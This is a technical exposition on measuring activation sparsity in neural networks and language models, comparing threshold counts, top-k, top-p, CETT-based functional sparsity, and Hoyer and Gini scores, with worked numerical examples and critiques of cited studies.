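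Luo and colleagues cite Song and colleagues for the claim that language models tend to be sparser on more formatted data, such as code and multiple-choice questions. The measurements support a narrower claim, because ReluLLaMA-7B stays between 66 and 68 percent sparsity on every dataset and is slightly less sparse on code than on Wikipedia. Song and colleagues limit their explanation to models with the penalty. They suggest that formatted text requires less varied knowledge, which lets such a model use fewer units.

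That explanation is plausible but untested. ReluLLaMA is a separately trained model, so the penalty may not be the only relevant difference. The smaller ProSparse model also fits the pattern less well. Its figure for questions and answers is close to that for Wikipedia and lower than that for code, although the question-and-answer data has the more rigid format.

The sparsity measured on a training mixture also depends on the mixture's proportions. ProSparse-7B has a headline sparsity of 89.3 percent, but the equally weighted average of the nine datasets that Song and colleagues list separately is 92.2 percent. On Wikipedia alone, the model's sparsity is 84.3 percent.

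The sparsity a model tolerates also depends on the task. Szatkowski and colleagues computed critical sparsity, the highest sparsity that keeps the loss of accuracy within 1 percent, separately for each benchmark. Gemma3 models generally tolerated more zeroing on tasks where their accuracy was higher, but there were many exceptions. LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked words over several steps, had a critical sparsity of about 51 percent on WinoGrande, a test of resolving pronouns, and about 83 percent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

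Some of this spread could come from the scoring. If a model originally solves 60 problems in a test, one more wrong answer puts it below 99 percent of its original score, so critical sparsity on small tests can depend on a single answer. Scoring is less likely to explain a gap as wide as the one between WinoGrande and PIQA, but small differences between tasks are weak evidence without error bars.

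The task mattered much less in two mixture-of-experts models, which replace each feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few of them per token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, Szatkowski and colleagues found nearly the same average critical sparsity on every task, although the maximum for a single expert sometimes changed. They think the sparsity of individual experts varies between tasks, but that these differences average out across the experts.

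The right text depends on the purpose of the measurement. To describe a model in general, it makes sense to use held-out text from the training distribution, as Luo and colleagues did. To estimate savings in a chat product, dialogue is better. When two models are compared, both should process the same text, even though their tokenisers may split it into different numbers of tokens. For a network that adds numbers modulo 113, a researcher can avoid the choice by running every possible input.

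### Padding and first tokens

Software usually processes several texts at once and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. The feed-forward layers compute activations at the padding positions too, and these activations enter the table as ordinary rows unless the researcher removes them.

Suppose a batch contains one text of 512 tokens and one of 128, padded to 512. Then 384 of the 1,024 rows, or 37.5 percent, are padding. If 5 percent of units are active on real tokens and 1 percent on padding, the measured average is 3.5 percent. Padding could also raise the average if it activated more units than real tokens do. A unit that fires only on padding would wrongly count as alive. The attention mask marks which positions hold real text, so it can be used to drop the padding rows before computing anything.

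The first token of a text is real data, but it is unusual because, in a model that reads from left to right, attention at the first position has no earlier tokens to draw on. Many models also begin every text with the same special marker, which makes the first row of activations identical for every text. This row is 0.2 percent of the data in 512-token sequences, where it barely affects the mean L0, but 10 percent in ten-token prompts.

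The first position also often has extremely large values, which can distort any statistic that depends on total magnitude. Szatkowski and colleagues found strangely high sparsity in the gate values of some Gemma3-27B layers. Their rule keeps just enough of the largest values to reach a chosen share of the total magnitude. They suspect that a few massive values made up nearly all of the total, so the rule discarded almost everything else, but they did not investigate further. Computing the statistic with and without the first position is an easy way to check whether that position distorts it.

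### Averages that hide layers or create activity

In the network Wild and Anderson measured, layer 0 leaves 87 percent of its units unused and layer 5 leaves 4 percent. Averaging their six per-batch figures gives 69.7 percent, which misleadingly suggests moderate idle capacity throughout the network.

Song and colleagues also found that the lower layers of their models were much denser than the higher ones. When they raised the ReLU cut-off in ProSparse-7B from zero to 0.01, average sparsity rose only from 88.1 to 89.3 percent. The lower layers became considerably sparser, while the higher layers hardly changed.

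When layers differ in width, the method of averaging matters too. If 10 percent of the units are active in a layer of 1,000 and 40 percent in a layer of 4,000, the mean of the two percentages is 25 percent, but 1,700 of the 5,000 units are active, which is 34 percent. Song and colleagues average the layers' percentages, whereas the NeuroBench metric pools the counts. The two methods agree when all layers have the same width and the same number of rows.

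A more serious error is to average the activations before computing the statistic. In network A, every unit's average activation is 0.25. An L0 computed from these averages is 4, although only one unit is active on each input, and the concentration score falls from 1 to 0. In network B, either order gives an L0 of 1 and a score of 1, so testing the code on an example like B would not reveal the mistake.

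For ReLU units, the L0 of the averaged activations is the number of units that fired at least once, because ReLU outputs are never negative and any firing makes the average positive. Wild and Anderson's code uses this for the sequence and batch counts, summing each unit's activations over the tokens and counting the sums above zero. The same calculation would be far too high as a per-token figure, giving 95.6 percent instead of 3.0 percent in layer 5.

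With GELU, SiLU and gated layers, averaging over tokens before applying the threshold is unreliable even for counting units that were ever active, because positive and negative values can cancel. A unit with an intermediate value of 0.2 on one token and −0.2 on the next averages zero. The researcher has to apply the threshold to each token's absolute value before combining the results.

Neuroscientists average responses before computing sparsity because a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from one trial to the next. *Parallel processing by distinct classes of principal neurons in the olfactory cortex*, for example, uses each cell's mean response over repeated trials with the same odour. A network that runs without randomness gives the same activations every time it processes the same input, so this reason for averaging doesn't apply to it.

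## Counting active units with L0 and a threshold

To compute L0, the number of active units on one input, a researcher chooses a threshold $\varepsilon$ and counts the activations whose magnitude exceeds it:

$$L_0(a) = \#\{\, j : |a_j| > \varepsilon \,\}$$

For the activations (0.8, 0, 0.003, −0.2), L0 is 3 with a threshold of zero and 2 with a threshold of 0.01.

A zero threshold suits ReLU and squared ReLU, and *BitSparse* uses it on the squared ReLU outputs of Nemotron-H. The count still depends slightly on numerical precision, because squaring a small activation can give a result too small to store. In 16-bit half precision, for example, the square of any positive activation below about 0.00017 becomes zero, so the unit counts as active before squaring and inactive after it.

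Hurley and Rickard call the zero-threshold count "completely inappropriate" for noisy data, because it counts a tiny value the same as a large one. Raising the threshold solves this problem but makes the count depend on the scale of the values. With a threshold of 1.5, the list (0, 1, 3, 5) has two active values. Doubling every value gives (0, 2, 6, 10), which has three, although the proportions are the same. With a threshold of zero, both lists have three.

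### Why the count jumps in a GELU layer

Suppose the pre-activations of a GELU layer follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The share of inactive units then follows directly from the formula for GELU:

| Threshold | Pre-activations that count as inactive | Share inactive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.02, and below −2.67 | 2% |
| 0.1 | −0.25 to 0.18, and below −1.50 | 23% |
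| 0.15 | −0.47 to 0.25, and below −1.09 | 42% |
| 0.164 | −0.59 to 0.27, and below −0.93 | 51% |
| 0.17 | everything below 0.28 | 61% |
| 0.2 | everything below 0.32 | 63% |

Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.17 adds 19 points to the share of inactive units, while raising it from 0.17 to 0.2 adds only about 2. The jump comes from the dip in GELU's curve, which has a minimum value of −0.16997. At any threshold below 0.16997, a band of moderately negative pre-activations still counts as active. At a threshold of 0.1, this band runs from −1.50 to −0.25. It narrows as the threshold rises and is gone at 0.17, where every negative pre-activation counts as inactive. Negative values make up half of all pre-activations, and small positive values add the other 11 points to the inactive share.

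SiLU has the same kind of jump at about 0.28, the depth of its dip. In a gated layer, the jump applies only to the gate values, because multiplying by the up value can make the product larger or smaller.

Rescaling the pre-activations changes the result again. The table below gives the share of inactive units when the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, 1 or 2:

| Standard deviation | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.17 |
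|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 33% | 71% |
| 1 | 2% | 23% | 61% |
| 2 | 10% | 31% | 56% |

Exactly half of the pre-activations are negative in every row, but the inactive share changes with the standard deviation, in a direction that depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.01, doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the inactive share, because more pre-activations fall far below zero, where GELU's output is tiny. At 0.17, the same change lowers the share, because fewer pre-activations fall between 0 and 0.28.

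Pre-activations in a trained network are rarely centred on zero, so the percentages will differ. The jump will stay in the same place because its position depends only on the shape of GELU.

### One threshold for the whole network

The easiest rule to apply is a single threshold for all layers. In *Activation Concentration*, Yang, Anik and colleagues (2026) tested five such thresholds, from 0.10 to 0.20, on seven diffusion models, which generate images, video, sound or movement by removing noise step by step. They treated a unit as inactive only if it stayed below the threshold on every token, then zeroed the inactive units and compared the output with the unmodified model's.

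In MDM, a model of human movement, raising the threshold from 0.164 to 0.17 raised the share of inactive units from 12.1 to 34.3 percent, and the output error rose 570-fold. In MLD, another movement model, the inactive share rose from 58.3 to 88.0 percent and the error rose about eightfold.

GELU's minimum, in absolute value, lies between these two thresholds, which probably explains much of the jump. At 0.164, a single token with a pre-activation between −0.93 and −0.59 keeps a unit active, but at 0.17 no negative pre-activation can. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the quality of DiT, an image model, fell more gradually over the same range.

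Requiring a unit to be inactive on every token also lowers the count of inactive units. At a threshold of 0.164, about 85 percent of MDM's individual activations were inactive, but only 12.1 percent of its units were inactive on every token. If tokens were independent and each had an 85 percent chance of falling below the threshold, a unit would stay inactive over six tokens 38 percent of the time, and over 256 tokens almost never. Yang and colleagues use this stricter count because the hardware they study can skip a unit only when all of its activations in a batch are negligible.

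Another problem with a global threshold is that activations in language models differ in size between layers. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, measured how much each unit adds to its layer's output in LLaMA-2 7B and found that the average contribution grows with depth. When they divided each contribution by the largest in its layer, the distributions looked much alike across layers. A threshold that separates large from small contributions in an early layer could therefore count nearly every unit in a late layer as active, even if contributions are equally concentrated in both layers.

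### Fixed top-k and thresholds for each layer

Top-k avoids the problem of scale by keeping the $k$ largest magnitudes and treating the rest as inactive. In a layer of $n$ units the sparsity is then always

$$s = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

Top-k selection keeps a fixed number of units on every token, so the researcher chooses the sparsity in advance. For example, keeping 2,150 of the 14,336 units in a layer of Llama 3 8B gives 85 percent sparsity on any text, and keeping the same fraction in another model would give the same figure. The figure is therefore informative about a network only when the network's performance at that sparsity is also measured. Yin and Li used top-k when they compared gate and up values.

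A separate threshold for each layer is more flexible. *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) describes CATS, a method that sets each threshold from a percentile of the layer's activations. The user picks a target sparsity, such as 50 percent, and runs the model on up to 500 examples from the training data. For a 50 percent target, the threshold is the magnitude that half of the recorded values fall below.

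Luo and colleagues treat CATS as equivalent to top-k because it aims for the same sparsity in every layer. The equivalence holds for average sparsity on the calibration text, but the number of active units can still vary from token to token and drift on new text. If a layer calibrated to 50 percent sparsity is 60 percent sparse on dialogue, the extra 10 points reflect a real difference between the dialogue and the calibration text.

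TEAL, a related method, sets a separate threshold for the input to each weight matrix. According to *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025), a single calibration on about 20,000 tokens allows 40 to 50 percent sparsity with little loss of accuracy. TEAL's overall target is the share of a layer's weights that the model can skip while generating a token. This differs from the share of inactive units, because the matrices can have different sparsity levels.

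Choosing a threshold to meet a sparsity target can also make a layer look sparser than it is. Yang and colleagues searched for a threshold in each layer that would leave a chosen share of units active. In DiT, the share of inactive units falls to about 10 percent late in generation, so meeting the target required some thresholds as high as 1.64. A GELU unit needs a pre-activation of about 1.7 to produce an output that large, so it makes little sense to call every unit below the threshold inactive. They judge 77.7 percent of the resulting saving in simulated running time to be an artefact. Reporting the thresholds alongside the sparsity makes such cases easy to spot.

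The sensitivity-aware method tries to avoid this by choosing thresholds according to how much they distort each layer's output. It tests several thresholds in each layer and applies the same distortion limit to every layer, so layers whose output is less affected by zeroing can be sparser.

### Top-p

Top-p keeps the activations with the largest magnitudes until they account for a fraction $p$ of the vector's L1 norm, which is the sum of the magnitudes of all its entries. Szatkowski and colleagues use this rule to measure critical sparsity.

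For the activations [5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5] and $p = 0.9$, the L1 norm is 10, so the retained values must add up to at least 9. Adding the values from largest to smallest gives running totals of 5, 8 and 9. Top-p therefore keeps three values and zeroes two, for an L0 of 3 and a sparsity of 40 percent. With $p = 0.91$ it would keep a fourth value, since the first three hold exactly 90 percent of the total.

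A simpler relative rule, called max-p, keeps every value that is at least a fraction $p$ of the largest. The table below compares the L0 from each rule on the same activations, on a version multiplied by 10, and on a version in which the 5 has become 100:

| Rule | [5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5] | All values × 10 | 5 replaced by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero threshold | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Threshold of 0.75 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
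| Top-k, $k = 2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Max-p, $p = 0.2$ | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Top-p, $p = 0.9$ | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Scaling all the values by the same factor doesn't affect top-p or max-p, but one very large value can make the rest count as inactive. Szatkowski and colleagues point out that an extreme outlier could produce sparsity even at $p = 1$, because adding a tiny number to a huge total may not change the stored total.

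The same $p$ can also give a different L0 under a different version of the rule. Squaring the activations in the example before applying top-p gives 25, 9, 1, 0.25 and 0.25. The first two hold 96 percent of the total, so L0 falls from 3 to 2 at $p = 0.9$.

Top-p gives a nonzero sparsity even for random numbers. If a large layer's activations followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the largest 65 percent by magnitude would hold 90 percent of the L1 norm, so top-p with $p = 0.9$ would give a sparsity of 35 percent. A sparsity of 40 percent at that setting would therefore be only slightly higher than random values produce.

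### CETT

All of these rules look at the size of an activation, but a unit's effect on the output also depends on its output weights. Zhang and colleagues instead measure the vector that a unit adds to the layer's output. In a gated layer, this is the unit's intermediate value multiplied by its column of $W_{\text{down}}$:

$$n_j = i_j\, w_j, \qquad \lVert n_j \rVert_2 = |i_j|\,\lVert w_j \rVert_2$$

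Here $w_j$ is the column and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the length of a vector. A unit is inactive if its output vector is shorter than a threshold. To choose the threshold, they use the cumulative error of tail truncation, or CETT, which is the relative error in the layer's output after skipping the inactive units:

$$\mathrm{CETT} = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{j \in D} n_j \right\rVert_2}{\left\lVert \sum_{j} n_j \right\rVert_2}, \qquad D = \{\, j : \lVert n_j \rVert_2 < \varepsilon \,\}$$

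The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on sample text and record the length of every unit's output vector.
2. Set an upper limit for CETT, such as 0.2.
3. Take several quantiles of the recorded lengths as candidate thresholds, and use a binary search to find the largest one that keeps the average CETT under the limit.
4. Count the units whose output vectors are shorter than that threshold as inactive.

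Measuring output vectors removes an ambiguity of scale in gated layers. Multiplying one unit's row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by 10 and dividing its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but it makes the unit's intermediate value ten times larger, which might push it across a fixed threshold. Its output vector stays the same, so whether the unit counts as active under CETT does not change.

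The error is also smaller when the skipped outputs cancel. Suppose four units add the vectors (4, 0), (0, 3), (0.6, 0) and (−0.5, 0). Their sum is (4.1, 3), with length 5.08. A threshold of 0.55 skips only the last unit and gives a CETT of 0.5/5.08, or about 0.10. A threshold of 1 skips the last two, which almost cancel, so CETT falls to 0.1/5.08, or about 0.02.

Luo and colleagues write that CETT always rises with the threshold, which a binary search requires. The four-unit example shows that on a single token, CETT can fall as the threshold rises. Averaging over many tokens should remove most of these reversals, and in Luo and colleagues' measurements, perplexity and the active fraction both changed steadily with the CETT limit.

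Zhang and colleagues could skip about 70 percent of the units in LLaMA-2 7B at a CETT of 0.2. Average benchmark performance fell by about 1 percent at that level, and by more than 5 percent when they skipped 95 percent of the units. A 20 percent error in a layer's output may reduce performance so little because each feed-forward layer only adds its output to the residual stream, where the relative error can be much smaller.

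*Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models* (2024) adopts 0.2 as a standard limit for LLaMA models because performance stays stable up to that point. The same limit may not be as harmless in another model.

### Tying the threshold to performance

Luo and colleagues choose an acceptable drop in performance instead of guessing a CETT limit. Their measure, CETT-PPL-1%, is the sparsity at which perplexity on a validation text is 1 percent higher than with all units active. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average prediction loss per token, so a 1 percent rise means the loss increases by about 0.01.

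A binary search sets the CETT limit, starting halfway between 0 and 1. Each step finds the threshold in each layer that meets the limit, then measures perplexity with the inactive units skipped. If perplexity has risen by less than 1 percent, the next limit is higher; otherwise it is lower. The search keeps halving the range until it is very small, and the inactive units are then counted at the final setting.

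Critical sparsity instead limits the loss of benchmark accuracy to 1 percent. Szatkowski and colleagues find it by applying top-p with a range of values of $p$, using the same value in every layer each time. They describe their results as a lower bound because a rule adapted to each layer might remove more units.

### Which rule finds the most inactive units

Luo and colleagues compared the rules on their family of gated models, some with ReLU and some with SiLU. They tested a global threshold, top-k, CETT and, for the ReLU models, a zero threshold. At any given sparsity, CETT gave the lowest perplexity and equal or better scores on downstream tasks.

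Even in the ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, CETT-PPL-1% gave an active fraction 61 percent lower than a zero threshold did. If 20 percent of units had nonzero activations, for example, only 7.8 percent would count as active under CETT-PPL-1%. Skipping most of the units that fire in this model therefore raises perplexity by just 1 percent.

CETT differed from top-k in two ways, so the comparison does not show why CETT does better. Top-k and the global threshold ranked units by their gate values, while CETT ranked them by the length of their full output vectors, which also depends on the up value and the output weights. CETT also let sparsity vary between layers, which top-k did not. Running top-k on the lengths of the output vectors would separate the two explanations.

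Results from Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that the choice of values to rank matters more than the rule for selecting among them. When they applied top-p and top-k to the same values in the smallest model of each family, the trade-offs between sparsity and accuracy were very similar, while max-p did worse in some cases. They prefer top-p mainly for convenience, since the same few values of $p$ work across models of different sizes.

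Luo and colleagues also checked whether a 1 percent rise in perplexity is harmless on benchmarks. They averaged the scores of ten models, one with ReLU and one with SiLU at each of five sizes:

| Rise in perplexity | Commonsense reasoning | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| None (all units active) | 54.78% | 41.87% |
| 1% | −0.16 points | −0.30 points |
| 5% | −0.50 points | −2.21 points |
| 10% | −0.45 points | −3.64 points |

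The average loss at 1 percent is small, and it comes entirely from the ReLU models. They lost an average of 0.44 points on commonsense reasoning and 0.68 on reading comprehension, while the SiLU models gained about 0.1 on each. The results have no error bars, so differences this small could be noise.

The 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model, the source of the 61 percent figure, had the largest drops in score of all ten models. It lost 0.9 points on commonsense reasoning and 1.6 on reading comprehension, or 1.6 and 3.6 percent of its original scores. It would therefore fail the 99 percent requirement for critical sparsity on both groups of tasks, even though its perplexity rose by only 1 percent, which is within the tolerance of the perplexity-based measure.

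The check also covers only fairly easy tasks. The models were too small to score above chance on harder tests, including mathematics and programming, so those tests could not detect a loss of performance.

### Tolerance to deletion

CETT-PPL-1% and critical sparsity measure functional sparsity, the share of activations that a model can lose without much harm, rather than the number of units that fire. Two networks can be identical up to and including one feed-forward layer but have different layers after it. That layer then has the same activations in both networks, and so the same L0. But if the later layers of one network are less sensitive to errors, its critical sparsity in that layer will be higher.

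Zhang and colleagues defend the broader definition by comparing units to biological neurons, which still send occasional signals when dormant. They argue that a unit with a very weak output has a negligible effect and should count as inactive. This definition is reasonable for SiLU and GELU networks, where a zero threshold would count almost every unit as active. It is also the right one for an engineer who wants to know how much computation a model can skip.

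Ignoring small outputs is harder to justify for interpretability, because a researcher who wants to know which inputs a unit responds to needs a record of its responses, including those the model could do without. Small outputs can also matter in combination, as Kong and colleagues found when they removed negative values from many ordinary units at once. CETT accounts for this better than a plain threshold because it measures the combined error from all the skipped units.

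The result also depends on the data. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that commonsense reasoning was much less sensitive to the tolerance than reading comprehension in their benchmarks. Szatkowski and colleagues argue that methods should not calibrate thresholds on a separate dataset, because critical sparsity varies so much between tasks. Top-p avoids calibrating a fixed threshold, since it sets a new cut-off for every token. But finding the critical $p$ still requires benchmark scores, so critical sparsity depends on the choice of benchmarks just as CETT-PPL-1% depends on the validation text.

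The tolerance is a matter of judgement too. Someone who looked only at commonsense reasoning could accept a 10 percent rise in perplexity, which lowers the score by less than half a point, and report a much sparser model. Even with a tolerance of about 1 percent, the figures are hard to compare across papers. LLaMA-2 7B reaches about 70 percent sparsity in the work of Zhang and colleagues, while the critical sparsity of Llama 3.1 8B is 51.9 percent for intermediate values. The models, selection rules and benchmarks all differ, and the two figures alone are not enough to identify which of these causes the gap.

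A curve of performance against sparsity is more informative than either figure because readers can apply their own tolerance for lost performance. For a ReLU model, the zero-threshold count belongs next to the curve because it gives the sparsity available without reducing performance.

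## Computing Hoyer sparsity and the Gini index

Hoyer sparsity and the Gini index don't require a cut-off between active and inactive units, as counting active units does. Each uses all the activations on one input and measures how unevenly the total magnitude is spread across units, so an output of 0.001 has almost no effect on either score.

### The two formulas

Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, introduced his score for a method that splits a table of data, such as face images, into a small set of parts. He wanted to choose in advance how sparse the parts would be. The score compares the L1 norm (the sum of the magnitudes) with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares):

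$$H(a) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert a\rVert_1 / \lVert a\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The ratio of the norms is 1 when only one value is nonzero and $\sqrt{n}$ when all the magnitudes are equal. The rest of the formula maps these extremes to scores of 1 and 0, respectively.

For the activations [0, 1, 3, 5], the L1 norm is 9 and the L2 norm is $\sqrt{35}$, or about 5.916. Their ratio is about 1.521. There are four activations and $\sqrt{4} = 2$, so the Hoyer sparsity is (2 − 1.521)/(2 − 1), or about 0.479.

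The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Hurley and Rickard recommend it as a measure of sparsity. It sorts the magnitudes from smallest, $a_{(1)}$, to largest, $a_{(n)}$, and weights each one by its rank:

$$G(a) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{a_{(k)}}{\lVert a\rVert_1}\cdot\frac{n-k+\tfrac12}{n}$$

On the same four activations, the weights are 3.5/4, 2.5/4, 1.5/4 and 0.5/4, and the weighted sum is 2.375. Dividing by 9, doubling and subtracting from 1 gives a Gini index of about 0.472.

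The two scores are close here by coincidence. Repeating each value, to give [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5], lowers Hoyer sparsity to about 0.370 but leaves the Gini index at 0.472.

The code has to sort each row of activations separately. *Hippocampal Ripple Diversity organises Neuronal Reactivation Dynamics in the Offline Brain* applies an equivalent Gini formula to the spike counts of groups of brain cells. It describes the counts as being in ascending order, but also describes one fixed ranking of the cells for every set of counts. Both can be true only if the cells' spike counts always fall in the same order. If a fixed ranking left the activations [5, 3, 1, 0] in that order, they would score −0.472 instead of 0.472.

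### What a given score corresponds to

The scores are easiest to read when $k$ of the $n$ units are active and all $k$ have the same activation. Then

$$G = 1 - \frac{k}{n}, \qquad H = \frac{\sqrt{n}-\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

When all active units have the same magnitude, the Gini index equals the sparsity rate, the fraction of units that are inactive. With 10 percent of units active, the Gini index is 0.90 at any width. Hoyer sparsity depends on width and is 0.76 in a layer of 100 units and 0.69 in a layer of 10,000, so a Hoyer score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 percent of the units are inactive.

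A Hoyer score converts into a more intuitive number. Yang, Wen and Li (2019), in *DeepHoyer*, use the squared ratio $\lVert a\rVert_1^2/\lVert a\rVert_2^2$ as a training penalty that makes network weights sparse. They point out that it runs from 1 to $n$, the same range as L0. When $k$ units are equally active it equals $k$, so it works as an effective number of active units. For [0, 1, 3, 5] it is 81/35, or about 2.3, against an L0 of 3. To recover it from a Hoyer score, compute

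$$k_{\text{eff}} = \left(\sqrt{n} - H(\sqrt{n}-1)\right)^2$$

A Hoyer score of 0.69 in a layer of 14,336 units, for example, corresponds to about 1,430 equally active units.

Hoyer sparsity and the Gini index can also disagree about which of two layers is sparser. Consider two layers of 100 units:

| Activations | L0 | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit at 50, the other 99 at 1 | 100 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
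| 50 units at 1, the other 50 at 0 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The L2 norm in Hoyer sparsity squares each activation, so a single very large value can dominate it. The Gini index weights activations by rank, which limits the influence of any one unit. In a language model, the first token of a text often produces extremely large values, so Hoyer sparsity can be high on that token even if nearly all the other units have similar, moderate activations. When the two scores diverge, it helps to inspect the largest few activations first.

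*A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses Hoyer's score because rescaling doesn't affect it, but describes it as "arguably measuring skewness, rather than sparsity". The score more closely measures relative spread. For example, the activations (5, 5, 0, 0) are symmetric about their mean, so their skewness is zero, but their Hoyer sparsity is 0.59.

### The six criteria

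Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six properties that a measure of sparsity should have. Four of the properties come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on unequal incomes, which explains their names. The table applies each change to [0, 1, 3, 5], where Hoyer sparsity starts at 0.479 and the Gini index at 0.472:

| Criterion | Change | Sparsity should | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
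| Robin Hood | Move 1 from the 5 to the 1, giving [0, 2, 3, 4] | fall | 0.329 | 0.361 |
| Scaling | Double every value | stay the same | 0.479 | 0.472 |
| Rising Tide | Add 0.5 to every value | fall | 0.360 | 0.386 |
| Cloning | Duplicate the list | stay the same | 0.370 | 0.472 |
| Bill Gates | Raise the 5 to 20 | rise | 0.815 | 0.646 |
| Babies | Add a zero | rise | 0.578 | 0.578 |

Hoyer sparsity fails only Cloning. The Gini index meets all six criteria and is the only one of the fifteen measures to do so.

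Hurley and Rickard test L0 as a count of zeros, which meets only the Scaling and Babies criteria. The count stays the same when magnitude moves from one active unit to another, when the largest value increases, or when a constant is added to a list with no zeros. Duplicating a list doubles the count. Dividing the count by the number of units gives the sparsity rate, which duplication doesn't change. The sparsity rate therefore meets three criteria, the same number as kurtosis in the form Hurley and Rickard use.

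Despite these results, L0 is still a reasonable statistic for an engineer who only wants to skip zeros. The criteria describe unequal sharing, which is irrelevant to that purpose.

Checking the Cloning criterion numerically requires a full duplicate of the list. Hurley and Rickard print [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5] as the duplicate of [0, 1, 3, 5], leaving out a 3 and a 5. That shorter list has a Gini index of 0.567, which would make the index appear to fail the criterion.

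### An inconsistency in the table of results

One entry in Hurley and Rickard's table cannot be right. They find that Hoyer sparsity meets Rising Tide but that the plain ratio $R = \lVert a\rVert_2/\lVert a\rVert_1$ does not. Hoyer sparsity depends on the activations only through this ratio:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - 1/R}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

For a fixed $n$, $H$ rises and falls with $R$. Adding a constant to every value leaves $n$ unchanged, so the two measures either both pass this test or both fail it.

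To see which verdict is correct, write $\mu$ for the mean of the values and $\sigma^2$ for their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Then

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\right)$$

Adding a positive constant raises the mean and leaves the variance unchanged, so $R$ falls unless all the values are equal, a case the criterion excludes. Both measures therefore meet Rising Tide. Hurley and Rickard conclude that the plain ratio fails it because they made an algebraic error when simplifying an inequality. In their own test case, $R$ falls from 0.657 for [1, 3, 5] to 0.637 for [1.5, 3.5, 5.5], as the criterion requires. The plain ratio therefore meets four criteria instead of three, and their conclusions about Hoyer sparsity and the Gini index are still correct.

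### Comparing layers of different widths

The Cloning criterion matters because networks differ in width. A feed-forward layer in Llama 3 8B is 28 times as wide as the 512-unit layer in the addition network. Suppose that on some input, 51 of the 512 units have the same nonzero activation and the rest are zero. Joining 28 copies of this row of activations gives a row as wide as Llama's layer. The distribution of activations is unchanged, but Hoyer sparsity falls from 0.716 to 0.690.

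Dividing the top and bottom of Hoyer's formula by $\sqrt{n}$ shows where the difference comes from:

$$H = \frac{1 - \dfrac{\lVert a\rVert_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\lVert a\rVert_2}}{1 - \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

Duplicating the activations leaves the numerator unchanged, because it depends only on their mean and mean square. The denominator approaches 1 as the layer gets wider. With the same numerator, the score is 14 percent higher at 64 units than in an infinitely wide layer, 4.6 percent higher at 512 and 0.8 percent higher at 14,336.

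Width alone therefore accounts for a difference of less than 4 percent between the two networks. That is too small to explain a large gap in Hoyer sparsity, but it could explain a gap of 0.02 or 0.03. The effect is larger for toy networks with a few dozen units. Reporting only the numerator removes this effect, but the maximum is then slightly below 1. For [0, 1, 3, 5], the numerator is 0.239 however many times the list is repeated. The Gini index also has a maximum below 1, at $1 - 1/n$.

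Hurley and Rickard concede that Cloning is debatable for some applications. A researcher who wants to examine every active unit by hand would have 51 to look at in the small network and 1,428 in the large one, but the score would be the same for both. L0 is therefore worth reporting alongside the score.

If the added units are silent, however, both scores rise. Adding four zeros to [0, 1, 3, 5], for example, raises Hoyer sparsity to 0.715 and the Gini index to 0.736. This is the intended behavior under the Babies criterion, but it means that a layer with many dead units can look highly concentrated even when its working units share their activity fairly evenly. Computing the scores with and without the dead units shows how much they contribute to the apparent concentration. Both formulas give 0/0 when every unit is silent, so the code must exclude such rows and report how many there were.

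### Random baselines

An untrained ReLU layer has a Hoyer score of about 0.44, so a similar score in a trained network is not by itself evidence that the network has learned to concentrate its activity.

The baseline follows from a simple calculation. If a layer's weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, and it has no offset, then on any fixed input its pre-activations are also independent and normal with mean zero. In a wide layer, the L1 norm is close to $n$ times the average magnitude, and the L2 norm is close to $\sqrt{n}$ times the root mean square. Hoyer sparsity therefore tends to

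$$H \to 1 - \frac{E|a|}{\sqrt{E[a^2]}}$$

where $E$ denotes an average. For the pre-activations themselves, with a standard deviation of 1, the average magnitude is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.798, and the root mean square is 1. The score tends to 0.20.

ReLU sets half of these values to zero. That halves the average magnitude to 0.399 and the mean square to 0.5, so the root mean square is 0.707. The ratio of the average magnitude to the root mean square is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.564, and the Hoyer score tends to 0.44.

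The corresponding limits for the Gini index are $\sqrt{2}-1$ (0.41) for normal values and $1/\sqrt{2}$ (0.71) after ReLU. The table shows how quickly the scores approach their limits:

| Values | Units | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Normal | 512 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Normal | 14,336 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| ReLU of normal | 64 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| ReLU of normal | 512 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
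| ReLU of normal | 14,336 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

With standard normal pre-activations, Hoyer sparsity tends to about 0.39 for GELU and 0.33 for SiLU. These values differ from ReLU's only because the mean square of the outputs differs. The average magnitude is 0.399 for all three functions, since the magnitudes of the outputs at $z$ and $-z$ always add up to exactly $|z|$.

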